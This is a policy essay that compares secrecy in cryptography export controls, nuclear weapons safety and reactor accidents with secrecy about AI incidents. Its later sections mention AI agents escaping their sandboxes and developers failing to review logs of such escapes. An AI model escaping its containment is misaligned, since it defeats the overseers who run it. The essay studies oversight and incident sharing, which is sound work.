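Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. She also found that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, since it set no firm deadline for officials to decide and gave applicants no prompt hearing in court. An appeals court agreed by two votes to one in May 1999, then withdrew its decision so a larger panel could rehear the case. The government rewrote its rules before the rehearing, and the lawsuit ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the constitutional question. Lawyers for an AI researcher could cite Patel's reasoning, but it would not bind another court.

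Money probably mattered at least as much as the lawsuit. By the 1990s Microsoft and other companies wanted to sell their best security products abroad, and the NSA and FBI had to defend the export limits in public, according to Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997). A National Research Council committee had weakened their case in 1996 by concluding that the advantages of widespread cryptography "on balance, outweigh its disadvantages", as quoted in CDT's *NRC Report Calls Admin Crypto Policy Into Question* (1996). Officials could hardly claim that the committee had not seen the evidence, since 13 of its 16 members had security clearances, as a participant in the debate noted in *Fight-Censorship Dispatch #11* (1996).

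The government relaxed its export controls in stages. In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list, and let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to add a way to recover keys. In 1998 it dropped that condition for 56-bit products. From January 2000, companies could sell retail products of any strength to most countries after a single technical review, and people could post public source code online if they notified the government.

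By then the government was choosing a replacement for DES by nearly the opposite method. In 1997 its standards agency, NIST, invited anyone in the world to propose a cipher and required the designers to explain their choices. NIST accepted fifteen candidates, and their designers and other cryptographers spent two years trying to break them. A rival team found a serious weakness in MAGENTA, Deutsche Telekom's entry, during the conference where its designers presented it. In October 2000 NIST chose a cipher by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). The NSA helped assess the candidates, and in 2003 it approved this publicly tested cipher for protecting classified information, including top secret documents.

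Inman has since conceded that his worst fears did not come true. Few people outside governments wanted encryption at first, so the difficulty of reading foreign messages grew much more slowly than he had expected. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that, if he faced the choice again, he would ask how quickly researchers could make good encryption available to protect companies' information. He was thinking of thefts such as that of parts of the F-35 fighter's design. This is strong testimony because Inman had every reason to defend his record. But the public cannot check how much intelligence the NSA lost, because the agency keeps that secret too.

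### Where the comparison with AI incidents holds and fails

The voluntary review could be a useful model for checking incident reports before publication. Wallerstein thought the review worked because the field had only a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year, the NSA understood the subject, and few papers caused trouble. AI safety research as a whole is far too large to fit that description, but reports of serious containment failures fit it better because only a few companies run the most capable models. It is much less certain that the NSA understands why models misbehave as well as it understood codes.

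Outside researchers in 2026 also face Hellman's problem. He could not avoid sensitive subjects because the NSA would not name them, and today's researchers cannot read the White House framework. DES shows that an agency can improve a system without explaining how, and an agency could likewise order a developer to change its sandbox without explaining why. Developers outside the arrangement would then be as unaware of the flaw as FEAL's designers were of differential cryptanalysis.

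The clearest difference between the two cases is that cryptographic knowledge was easy to reproduce. Diffie and Hellman could rediscover what GCHQ had hidden, and Gilmore needed only one copy of Merkle's paper. Outside researchers may provoke similar misbehaviour in models they can download, but they cannot reconstruct OpenAI's logs of the July attack. Bernstein's argument would not help them get the logs, because he wanted to publish something he had written himself. Xerox and the reported pause in AI code-breaking research are closer precedents, because in both cases companies with reasons to please the NSA apparently did what it asked.

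The failure of the old export controls is therefore weak evidence that secrecy about AI incidents would fail. Such secrecy might work very well, and then no outside researcher like Blaze could find what the official reviewers had missed.

In the 1970s the NSA wanted foreign codes to stay weak, so it had a direct interest in stopping people from publishing better ones. It has no obvious interest in keeping American companies' AI sandboxes weak, except when an escape reveals a software flaw that it wants to use for spying. On the other hand, open cryptography did less harm than Inman feared partly because people were slow to adopt it. Hackers already use AI, and they could try an escape method the day it was published.

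## How secrecy affected the safety of nuclear weapons

Outsiders got around the controls on cryptography partly by working out the same ideas themselves, but nobody outside the government could work out the wiring of a particular hydrogen bomb. Nearly everyone who argued about the safety of American nuclear weapons had a clearance, and the born-secret rule covered much of what they argued about. The weapons programme therefore gives some idea of how people learn about safety when nearly all of them are insiders.

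### Two ways to set off a bomb by accident

In a modern warhead, a shell of ordinary high explosive surrounds a core of plutonium called the pit. Detonators set off the explosive at several points at almost the same moment, and the blast squeezes the pit until it releases nuclear energy.

A crash or a fire could set off the explosive at a single point, which would squeeze the nuclear core unevenly. Designers try to make sure that this releases almost no nuclear energy, a property called *one-point safety*. An accident could also send stray electricity to the detonators. If they all fired together, the bomb would explode as designed, so the firing circuits have to prevent this even while the weapon burns or breaks apart.

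In 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's committee on nuclear weapons matters, put numbers on both aims. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) reprints them:

| Situation | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| The explosive goes off at any one point | 1 in a million that the nuclear yield exceeds the equivalent of four pounds of TNT |
| Normal storage and handling, before anyone arms the weapon | 1 in a billion per weapon, over its whole life, of a premature nuclear detonation |
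| An accident such as a fire or crash, before anyone arms the weapon | 1 in a million per weapon exposed of a premature nuclear detonation |

These limits are strict. If 30,000 weapons all met the second limit, the chance that any would ever go off in normal handling would be about 1 in 33,000.

In 1972, Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, found a way to meet the limit for accidents. Its engineers enclosed the parts that fire the bomb in a barrier and put two switches, called strong links, across the only openings. One closes when it receives a coded signal from the operator, and the other when it senses the motion of the weapon's planned flight. Tests indicated that each would fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand. If the two fail independently, both would fail in fewer than one in a million. A fierce enough fire might destroy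 both at once, so the engineers added a weak link, a part that the bomb needs in order to fire and that breaks before the strong links do.

Even without a nuclear yield, an exploding warhead can scatter plutonium over roughly a hundred square kilometres. Insensitive high explosive makes this much less likely because it detonates only in impacts above about 1,200 miles an hour, compared with about 100 for conventional high explosive. But it has only two-thirds of the energy per pound, so warheads that use it are heavier or weaker, which is one reason the military did not always want it.

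### What people knew about Goldsboro

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each. The breakup pulled out the pins that kept the first bomb from arming. The bomb's parachute opened, its battery started, and it went through nearly all the steps it would have over a target. One switch, still set to "safe", kept it from detonating. The second bomb, whose parachute failed, completed fewer of these steps.

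Sandia's engineers described all this in two reports in February 1961, according to the National Security Archive (2022), a research group that publishes declassified documents. *Document Reveals 1961 Nuclear Close Call Over North Carolina* says that the public knew about the crash and the bombs, but that the Air Force said there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion.

Despite the secrecy, part of the truth got out in 1962, when the physicist Ralph Lapp wrote that a single switch had prevented a detonation. In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, checked Lapp's account in a secret memo. He found serious errors, including a greatly overstated yield, but agreed that only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe, as quoted in *Final Switch Goldsboro 1961* (2013).

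The memo became public in September 2013, after the journalist Eric Schlosser requested it. Space War called it the first confirmation of how close the accident had come to a nuclear explosion, while Arms Control Wonk's *Ghosts in the Machine* (2013) said there was nothing new in the coverage. Both are partly right, because specialists had known the story for decades but could not prove it. For 52 years, the public had to weigh the Air Force's reassurance against a book that had the yield wrong, and the people who could have settled the matter were not free to speak.

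Sandia had the accident reports despite the secrecy, but its staff had not necessarily read them. PBS's *The Accident Report* describes Robert Peurifoy, who had worked at the laboratory since 1952, and Bill Stevens, who became the first head of its nuclear safety department, as shocked when they realized how vulnerable the weapons were to accidents. Since experienced weapons engineers were shocked, the reports had probably not circulated widely, even among people with clearances.

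### Peurifoy's campaign

The first two steps of safety learning, detecting a fault and explaining it, went fairly quickly. After two more bomber crashes, in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, Sandia's engineers burned and crushed weapon parts to see how they would fail. They found, for example, that a charred circuit board could start to conduct electricity. By 1972 they had an explanation and a remedy.

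Sharing the explanation and changing practice took much longer. The fullest account is Stevens's *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001). Stevens took part in many of these events and names the people he blames, so his judgements about motives need some caution.

Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. By the end of the year he had concluded that the older bombs carried by aircraft were a serious hazard and needed the new safety devices. His own colleagues were the first to resist. At a management meeting in February 1974, two vice presidents argued that refitting the bombs would suggest Sandia had been imperfect, that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway, and that the money would be better spent on research.

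Peurifoy and his boss, Glenn Fowler, then briefed the general in charge of weapons at the Atomic Energy Commission, who did nothing. On November 15, 1974, Fowler put their concerns in a letter. He recommended that the government retire or refit seven types of weapon over the next decade and replace four others. He also recommended that the government tell the Secretary of Defense about the risk and, until then, keep these weapons on ready alert only for missions that were "absolutely required".

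The Pentagon and the commission responded mainly by asking for more studies. Sandia's engineers travelled with their burned parts to give briefings, and by 1990 they had briefed about 5,000 people, including generals and heads of the military departments. In 1978 Sandia's plan for the stockpile reached the Pentagon, which accepted two of the proposed refits, asked for further study of ten weapon systems and excluded seventeen. The government eventually carried out three refits.

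The worst remaining case was the SRAM-A, a short-range missile with a nuclear warhead called the W69. Fueled bombers carried it while on alert beside runways. In February 1988 Peurifoy asked the Energy Department to have the government's top nuclear weapons council visit Sandia for a briefing, but got no reply. A year later Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, signed a letter of concern, which also got no reply. He had softened the draft and sent it to a less senior official to protect the laboratory's good relations with the department.

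In April 1989, Senator John Glenn, who was in New Mexico to help a colleague's election campaign, spent half a day at Sandia and heard Peurifoy's briefing. He took the matter to the Secretary of Energy, and that autumn the government began a formal study of the missile. On May 25, 1990, *The Washington Post* reported that the Pentagon had decided to leave the missile on alert. About two weeks later, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took it off alert while the study continued. In December, more than fifteen years after Fowler's letter, he made the removal permanent.

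The officials who resisted had clearances and had heard the evidence, so it is too simple to say that secrecy caused the delay and a newspaper ended it. These officials wanted new weapons more than repairs to old ones, disliked spending money on the stockpile, and in some cases resented interference from a civilian laboratory. Politicians with clearances had also tried to help. In 1978 the Senate Armed Services Committee "strongly recommended" insensitive explosive for all future nuclear weapons, yet by the beginning of 1990 only a quarter of the stockpile had it.

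Secrecy let officials ignore the engineers without embarrassment, because no reporter or voter could ask about an unanswered letter on a classified hazard. Cheney acted quickly after the newspaper story, which suggests that this lack of public scrutiny mattered. However, the Cold War was also ending, which made the missile less valuable, and Congress was already asking questions. Kidder's *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons* traces the congressional inquiry to testimony by the laboratory directors on February 27, three months before the story. Stevens thinks it "nonsensical" to credit the directors with resolving the issue. So the leak probably hastened a decision that other people had already made likely.

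Secrecy also interfered with learning inside the government. In the 1970s a Sandia employee worked full-time on the Joint Chiefs of Staff's own study of the stockpile, but the Joint Chiefs did not give Sandia the results. Stevens wanted government weapons specialists to read his history of safety work, so he wrote it for the lowest level of restriction. Sandia distributed it at a higher level, and the Energy Department also classified his shorter version as secret. The National Security Archive requested the history in 2014 and published a censored copy in 2022.

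### The Drell panel

In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee, joined by its Senate counterpart, asked three physicists to review the safety of the stockpile. Sidney Drell of Stanford chaired the panel. The other members were Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate at Berkeley, and John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory who worked for the defence contractor TRW. None of them ran the weapons programme, but all three had advised the government on weapons for years. The Secretary of Energy promised them full cooperation.

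They reported to the House Armed Services Committee in December. In the published report, they were concerned that serious safety problems, known for at least a decade, had "remained unattended for so many years". Twenty-two years after Walske's letter, only 52% of the stockpile had the modern electrical safety system. They also warned that nobody could confirm by experiment that a weapon met a limit of one in a million for every possible accident.

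Until about 1988, designers modelled accidents in two dimensions. Three-dimensional calculations on better computers then showed that the earlier results were sometimes misleading, and that some warheads were more likely to detonate by accident than anyone had believed. The designers found their own mistake, but only after those warheads had entered service.

The panel was most worried about the Navy's new Trident II missile. Up to eight warheads sat in a ring around the rocket's third stage, which used a propellant that could detonate. If a crane dropped the missile during loading, fragments of the motor might strike a warhead in several places at once, and one-point safety does not guarantee safety in that case. The warheads also used conventional explosive instead of the insensitive kind, which designers had rejected in 1983, partly because it would have reduced the missile's range by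 about a tenth or its load from eight warheads to seven. The panel found that nobody had collected enough data to say how dangerous this arrangement was.

After the report, the Navy began loading the missile into the submarine before attaching the warheads, according to Kidder, a Livermore physicist who wrote his own assessment for Congress in 1991. The change was useful and inexpensive, though the warheads kept their conventional explosive. The panel was not responsible for the SRAM-A's withdrawal, because Cheney had taken it off alert before they finished. The panel also praised the government for having quickly modified some nuclear artillery shells when a serious fault came to light. By 1995 the panel's concerns were mostly resolved, according to *Nuclear Weapons Safety* by the Los Alamos Study Group, an advocacy group with no motive to flatter the weapons programme. Retirements were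 a large part of the reason, but many of those weapons would have been retired anyway when the Cold War ended.

Kidder noticed that the older Trident warheads, which were far more numerous, also had conventional explosive and sat around the same kind of rocket stage. The panel's three distinguished members had largely overlooked this despite having full access, and it came to light because Congress had asked Kidder to look as well.

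The panel's published report explained the safety process and the general technology, but its chapter on individual weapons was secret. Seven months later, in a public report, Kidder graded each weapon in the stockpile from A to D. Twelve of the 31 types and versions he listed, including the SRAM-A's warhead, got a D because they had none of the three main modern safety features. In his report, asterisks replace a few test yields. The panel's secret chapter presumably contained much more about how the military handled each weapon, but the government could evidently have told the public which weapons lacked which safety features.

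Some of the reforms did not last. The panel wanted permanent "red teams", groups assigned to challenge each weapon's design and handling, and an advisory committee reporting directly to the Secretaries of Defense and Energy. An existing safety committee had been bringing problems to the government's top weapons council, but its members increasingly sent junior staff, and in 1994 the government merged it into another committee. Stevens thought safety had again become secondary to other business.

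### Sagan's argument and the replies to it

The political scientist Scott Sagan studied false alarms, bomber crashes and other near misses in the American nuclear forces for *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the best-known account of why such organizations fail to learn. He argued that staff hide mistakes because they expect blame, that commanders would rather blame an operator than a design, and that loyalty discourages people from criticizing their unit to outsiders. Secrecy then stops other units from learning what happened and excludes critics who don't share that loyalty.

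Some dangerous errors did recur. During the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile heading for Florida because a test tape was running when a satellite came into view. Seventeen years later, a training tape made a full-scale Soviet attack appear on the screens of the American warning centre.

What happened at Sandia fits much of Sagan's argument. Two vice presidents did not want to admit that the laboratory had been imperfect, and Welber weakened a warning to stay on good terms with his superiors. They acted out of concern for reputation and loyalty, motives that would exist without classification and that also exist at AI companies.

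Defenders of the nuclear weapons programme can fairly reply that no American nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and that insiders found most of the faults. When a safety review showed that a knowledgeable crew member could launch a Polaris missile by tampering with its circuits, Richard Shay of the Atomic Energy Commission refused to accept the Navy's first remedy. The Navy had to spend millions of dollars on further changes, and Shay got a pay rise. Insiders also sometimes had good safety reasons for secrecy. In 1961 Stevens worried that the training manuals explained the weapons well enough to help someone detonate one without permission, and he recommended giving them to fewer people.

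The absence of accidental nuclear detonations is only weak evidence that the weapons were safe. The American programme has had about thirty serious accidents. By a standard statistical rule, if something never happens in *n* independent trials, its probability could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence, which is one in ten for thirty accidents. Some of the early accidents involved bombs without their nuclear cores, so the useful sample is even smaller. We can conclude from the record that an accident was not very likely to cause a nuclear explosion, but not whether the risk was one in fifty or the required one in a million. Goldsboro counts as a success in that record because there was no nuclear explosion, although the engineers who examined the bomb were alarmed.

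Insiders could also be expected to find most of the faults, since nobody else was allowed to look. The second reply shows that cleared engineers can detect and explain faults very well, but not that they can get their superiors to act, which took fifteen years in Peurifoy's case.

### Cleared reviewers for AI

A government that classified AI incidents could still let outside scientists examine them. Drell's panel is one model. Another is JASON, a group of a few dozen scientists, mostly academics, that has studied technical and often secret questions for the US government since 1960. In 2006, JASON reviewed the weapons laboratories' estimates of how long plutonium pits last and concluded that most types would last at least a century. The government published a short unclassified version of the review. Officials deciding whether they needed new pits therefore had advice from people who would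 not be making them.

Cleared reviewers like the Drell panel would have advantages over the outsiders who visited OpenAI in August 2026. Congress, not the departments under review, chose the panel's subject, and the panel had about six months to work. Cleared reviewers could also read an agency's classified analysis.

But there are few such people. Drell's panel had three members, all from the same small world of weapons advisers, and many AI safety researchers could not get clearances. Reviewers also usually have to be invited. JASON works on questions that government agencies agree to fund, and in 2019 the Pentagon ended its contract with the group, which survived because the Energy Department's weapons agency took it over. An agency that had mishandled an AI incident might not ask for a review.

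Delay would be a worse problem for AI. Drell's panel arrived sixteen years after Fowler's letter, when the weapons he had worried about were still in service. AI companies replace their models within months, so a review that began even two years after an escape would describe a system nobody used. A standing group with a legal right to start work within days would be better. Sandia National Laboratories has since adopted something similar for weapons. Its independent assessors have their own funding and managers, and they review each weapon from design to dismantlement. But they belong to the institution they assess, so they could not replace a panel appointed by Congress.

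Reviewers of AI systems would also have fewer standards to measure against. Drell's panel could compare each weapon with limits the government wrote down in 1968, but no government has set an acceptable probability that a model will leave its sandbox. Under Ortega's incident regime, reviewers could check written safety claims, but the developer would write those claims.

Finally, the findings of a secret review of a bomb can reach everyone who needs to repair it. The government owned every W69, and a single order from Cheney took the missile that carried it off every alert bomber. No single order could reach everyone who runs a faulty type of AI sandbox, so cleared reviewers would need the authority to publish a technical account that other developers could use, and a deadline for publishing it. The Drell panel published its general findings but kept its chapter on particular weapons secret,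 and after an AI incident other developers would most need the equivalent of that chapter.

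## What hidden and shared reactor accidents taught

Power reactors, unlike American bombs, have many owners, and a fault in a shared design can go unnoticed at every plant that uses it. Reactor history also helps distinguish two kinds of secrecy, because some operators hid failures from each other while others shared them privately but told the public little.

| Case | What other operators learned | What the public learned | What followed |
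|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet RBMK reactors, 1975–1986 | A new rule, without the full reason for it | Almost nothing | The Chernobyl disaster |
| American power reactors, 1977–1979 | That an event had happened, but not what to do about it | About the same | The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island |
| American power reactors since 1979 | Detailed findings, through an industry institute | Basic event reports, but not the institute's analyses or ratings | No comparable accident |
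| US Navy reactors since the 1950s | Detailed findings, through one headquarters | Very little | No known reactor accident |

### Leningrad and Chernobyl

The RBMK is a Soviet power reactor in which graphite blocks slow the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction, and water flowing through separate tubes carries off the heat. The first RBMK at the Leningrad plant started up in 1973. In *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)*, Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina (2024) reconstruct the accident there on the night of November 30, 1975. They rely mostly on memoirs, including those of an engineer on the shift who blamed a colleague.

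The crew meant to disconnect a turbine they had already unloaded, but they disconnected the working one, and the reactor shut down. Xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, built up in the core and made the reactor hard to restart. To overcome the xenon, the crew pulled out nearly all the control rods, which the rules forbade. Only one part of the core regained power. It overheated, a tube burst, and the accident damaged nearly a hundred fuel bundles. Nobody warned the nearby town about the radioactivity that escaped.

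The Leningrad plant belonged to the ministry that made nuclear weapons, while the Ministry of Power was to run reactors of the same type at Kursk and Chernobyl. The weapons ministry investigated alone and kept the findings from Ministry of Power staff. Vitaly Borets, a trainee from Chernobyl, went to the control room the next day but could not read the shift log, because the plant's director had forbidden sharing it with Ministry of Power employees. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the tube.

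The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, reprints a 1991 report by a Soviet commission. The commission found that the people in charge of running RBMK plants never learned the real causes of the Leningrad accident, which operators elsewhere needed to know.

The reactor had two dangerous faults. The first was that the chain reaction sped up when water in the tubes turned to steam, because steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water. The faster reaction made more heat, and so more steam. The effect grew as the fuel aged and as operators withdrew control rods.

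The other fault was in the rods. A length of graphite hung below the neutron-absorbing part of each rod. When the rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. If an operator then pressed the emergency stop, the graphite moved down and pushed the water out of the bottom of the tube. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there briefly sped up. The rods also took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

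How much this mattered depended on how many rods were already in the core. According to calculations made after the disaster, the emergency stop worked strongly with the equivalent of about 30 rods in the core, but with seven it accelerated the reaction for the first eight seconds.

After the Leningrad accident, the authorities began requiring operators to shut the reactor down if the core held the equivalent of fewer than 15 rods. According to Nuclear Engineering International, staff at Chernobyl and other plants understood this rule as a way to keep power evenly spread through the core. They did not know that a low count also made the steam effect worse. The count was also inconvenient to get, because the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the controls and took 10 to 15 minutes.

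Early on April 26, 1986, the crew of Chernobyl's fourth reactor ran an electrical test with the control-rod count below the limit. Nobody knows for certain what started the surge that destroyed the reactor, but the IAEA's nuclear safety advisory group thinks that lowering the rods at the end of the test was probably decisive.

The NSA's unexplained improvements to the DES cipher worked because nobody could undo them while using the cipher. But reactor operators could override the rod limit whenever it got in their way, so they needed to know what it was for. AI engineers under pressure to finish a test may likewise ignore an instruction to stop when a particular warning sign appears if nobody has explained the reason for it.

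Secrecy only partly explains the Chernobyl accident. In late 1983, engineers starting up a new RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania discovered the fault in the control rods. The chief designer informed all the RBMK plants and announced a limit on how many rods operators could fully withdraw, but he never imposed it, and apparently everyone forgot about it. Many people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. The crew at Chernobyl also changed the test procedure on the spot, which the advisory group still considers inexcusable. An honest report on the Leningrad accident might therefore not have prevented Chernobyl, but it would have given the operators a reason to respect the limit.

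Concealment then misled the first international inquiry. In August 1986, Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that a series of operator violations had caused the disaster, and left out the fault in the rods. The advisory group found their account plausible and largely repeated it. Other analysts had trouble reproducing the surge from the published data, looked for an additional mechanism, and were apparently the first to suggest the rods in public. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. *Reasons and scale of the accident*, on the Chernobyl plant's own website, now criticizes the designers for not telling the staff about reactor shortcomings they knew of. Outsiders with incomplete data had caught an important omission, as METR and Redwood did when they questioned OpenAI's account of its agents' motive.

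### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio nuclear plant, and let cooling water escape. The valve was on top of the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the reactor's water under pressure. With the valve open, the water level in the tank rose even though the reactor was losing water. The operators relied on that level and cut back the emergency cooling. Fortunately, the reactor was at only 9% power, and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

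On March 28, 1979, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake with a reactor near full power. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted. The accident had no effects on public health, according to the American Nuclear Society's *What Did We Learn From Three Mile Island?*, but it ruined a plant that had operated commercially for three months.

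Nobody had classified the Davis-Besse event. The plant's owner had reported it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, and both the NRC and Babcock & Wilcox, the company that supplied the reactors at both plants, had looked into it. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, found several places where the warning got lost:

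- Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox asked for clearer instructions to operators. The request "fell between the cracks", and the commission thought that acting on it could have prevented the accident.
- Relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with the company's reactors. The company did not tell its customers or emphasize the problem in its own training.
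- An engineer at another utility raised a similar concern in April 1978. The company took nine months to reply and never passed the concern on to its customers.
- At Three Mile Island, analysts without a nuclear background screened the reports from other plants. Their summaries could take months to reach the training department and then wait there for months more. The department taught one two-hour class a year on what had happened elsewhere.

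The utility later filed a four-billion-dollar suit against the NRC for failing to tell it about Davis-Besse, as Devanney, in *TMI Lessons*, recounts.

The engineer's request and the count of stuck valves stayed inside the company, so this was not complete openness, but no law or secrecy rule stopped anyone from sending a one-page warning to every plant. Nobody had the job of reading the reports, working out which ones mattered and making sure that operators understood them, as NASA's analysts do for pilots' reports. The Kemeny Commission published its findings in October 1979, yet the IAEA concludes in its foreword to the Chernobyl report that Soviet plants had not acted on the lessons of Three Mile Island.

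AI companies have already repeated this failure. Anthropic, for example, had records of its own models' escapes but did not search them until OpenAI announced its incident.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The Kemeny Commission recommended that the industry set and police its own standards of excellence. In 1979 the utilities founded the nonprofit Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly because an accident at any one plant could ruin all of the utilities. In 2007 its board consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member utilities, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*.

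INPO's staff screen events at every plant, analyse those that could happen elsewhere and send the findings to all members, which nobody did after Davis-Besse. They also visit each plant every year or two, measure it against standards stricter than the law, and give it a rating. INPO cannot fine anyone, but a utility's chief executive does not want other chief executives to see a poor rating. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that insurers use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

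The public does not see the ratings or the analyses. INPO officials explained why in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO. They feared that utilities and their staff would be less candid if outsiders could read the results, and that a company facing public criticism would aim to meet the rules rather than exceed them.

Critical Mass, an anti-nuclear group founded by Ralph Nader, asked the NRC for INPO's event reports in 1984 and then sued. In 1991, a panel of judges wanted testimony from ordinary plant workers on whether confidentiality made them more willing to talk. The full D.C. Circuit threw out that decision and adopted a simpler test in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992). It ruled seven to four that the government may withhold commercial information a company has volunteered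 if the company would not normally publish it. The court never settled whether secrecy produced candour. An AI developer that volunteered an incident report could argue for withholding it from the public on the same grounds.

American reactors have improved. They produced 48% of their maximum possible output in 1971 and have since averaged about 90%, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. The frequency of unplanned outages is a better measure of safety, because most of them begin with an emergency shutdown, which strains the equipment. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) found that the risk of such outages fell after Three Mile Island. According to a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology model that Camacho cites, INPO helped reduce unexpected shutdowns.

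It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) treats the accident as the start of a sudden and permanent increase in NRC regulation, which began at about the same time as INPO. Even the industry's own lobby, NEI, lists INPO as one of several causes in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020). The system has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin liner to hold in the pressure. The damage had developed over years in which both INPO and the NRC visited the plant.

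Confidentiality has also reduced what the government publishes. GAO auditors found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC dropped a public notice about a possible safety problem because INPO had already warned the plants privately. This was a small number compared with the about 90 notices the NRC issued each year, and the plants' basic reports on each event stayed public. But readers of those reports could not tell that experts considered the problem relevant to other plants.

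Critical Mass later obtained 56 of INPO's confidential reports and evaluations, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* reported the group's claim that the NRC's public reports had mentioned fewer than half of the shortcomings INPO found. Outsiders could make this comparison only because the reports leaked. It is suggestive but not conclusive, because INPO's standards are stricter than the NRC's and some of the shortcomings it found would not have broken any rule.

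Even the regulator has limited access. In reply to a records request, the NRC (2019) said that its agreement with INPO gave it no access to the operating-experience reports on the institute's internal network. Camacho reports that the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has nonetheless cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer government inspections. Fewer inspections would make the public depend more on an organization whose work it cannot check.

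Membership is also voluntary. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs, but only one of nine companies in a government programme to build new kinds of reactor had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. The newcomers have not seen the benefits and may regard INPO as more red tape. New AI companies could react the same way to a similar club of developers.

### The US Navy's reactors

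The US Navy has run reactors on submarines and ships since 1955 and says it has never had a reactor accident. It lost two nuclear submarines in the 1960s but does not attribute either loss to a reactor accident. The reactor designs and most operating details are classified. The Navy is the main source for its own safety record, though an accident that released much radioactivity would be hard to hide from the foreign ports its ships visit.

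Admirers of the programme usually credit four features:

- **Central authority:** one headquarters, called Naval Reactors, controls design, construction, operation and repair. Its director serves an eight-year term and answers to both the Navy and the Energy Department.
- **Uniform design:** almost all the ships have used the same basic type of reactor, so a fault on one ship tells engineers where to look on the others.
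- **Strict training:** operators spend about a year in classrooms and on working training reactors before they join a ship, and they continue to take examinations afterwards.
- **Mandatory internal reporting:** ships must report even small faults and mistakes to headquarters, which looks for patterns and sends corrections to the whole fleet.

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the Navy's reactor programme, told Congress two months after Three Mile Island that no single gimmick explained the programme's success. He may have been right, since nobody can test its features separately. The Navy also has generous funding, military discipline and no need to sell electricity.

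Secrecy is unlikely to explain the US Navy's good reactor safety record, because the Soviet navy was at least as secretive and its reactors killed people repeatedly. Eight men died within weeks of a cooling failure on the submarine K-19 in 1961, and ten died in an explosion during refuelling near Vladivostok in 1985. The American system also doesn't catch every problem immediately. In 2007 the US Navy discovered that crew members on the submarine *Hampton* had skipped required checks of the reactor's water and falsified the records.

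The naval programme is also less closed than it looks. The NRC has reviewed new naval reactor designs, so the programme's headquarters is not the only judge of its own work. Former officers took the programme's methods into civilian plants, and INPO's first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first captain of the submarine *Nautilus*.

An AI developer has only some of these features. Its chief executive could give one person authority over every test, but nobody has that authority across the industry.

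AI development is only partly uniform. Thousands of agents can be copies of one model, so a tendency found in one probably exists in the rest. But companies replace their models within months and build their test environments differently, so a correction may soon be out of date. The engineers who run dangerous tests need no licence or common qualification.

AI companies could most easily outdo the Navy in reporting, because software can record what an agent does as it happens. Navy records can include checks that a sailor wrote down but never made. The developer still has to protect the logs from the agents and make sure someone reads them.

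### Secrecy between operators and secrecy from the public

The clearest warning in these cases is against secrecy between operators. The weapons ministry kept the causes of the Leningrad accident from people who were about to run the same type of reactor. No security benefit could justify this, because those people already had the reactor's designs. Secrecy from the public has a better record. INPO and Naval Reactors both withhold their detailed findings from outsiders, and the reactors they oversee have good safety records.

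Keeping reports secret from the public can still do harm. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations works alongside a regulator that can close a plant and publishes the basic facts of each event. Naval Reactors can order every ship to make a repair. AI companies that exchanged confidential reports without a regulator or a common commander would have the same secrecy without the safeguards that made it tolerable in these two organizations.

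Small failures would test such a group most. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* points out that experts drew the lessons of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima in public while the press watched, but that lesser events received much less attention. Davis-Besse was a lesser event, and so was the message board that an OpenAI team noticed in May. An institute like INPO could be most useful for such events, by employing people to read dull reports and telephone the companies that need to act.

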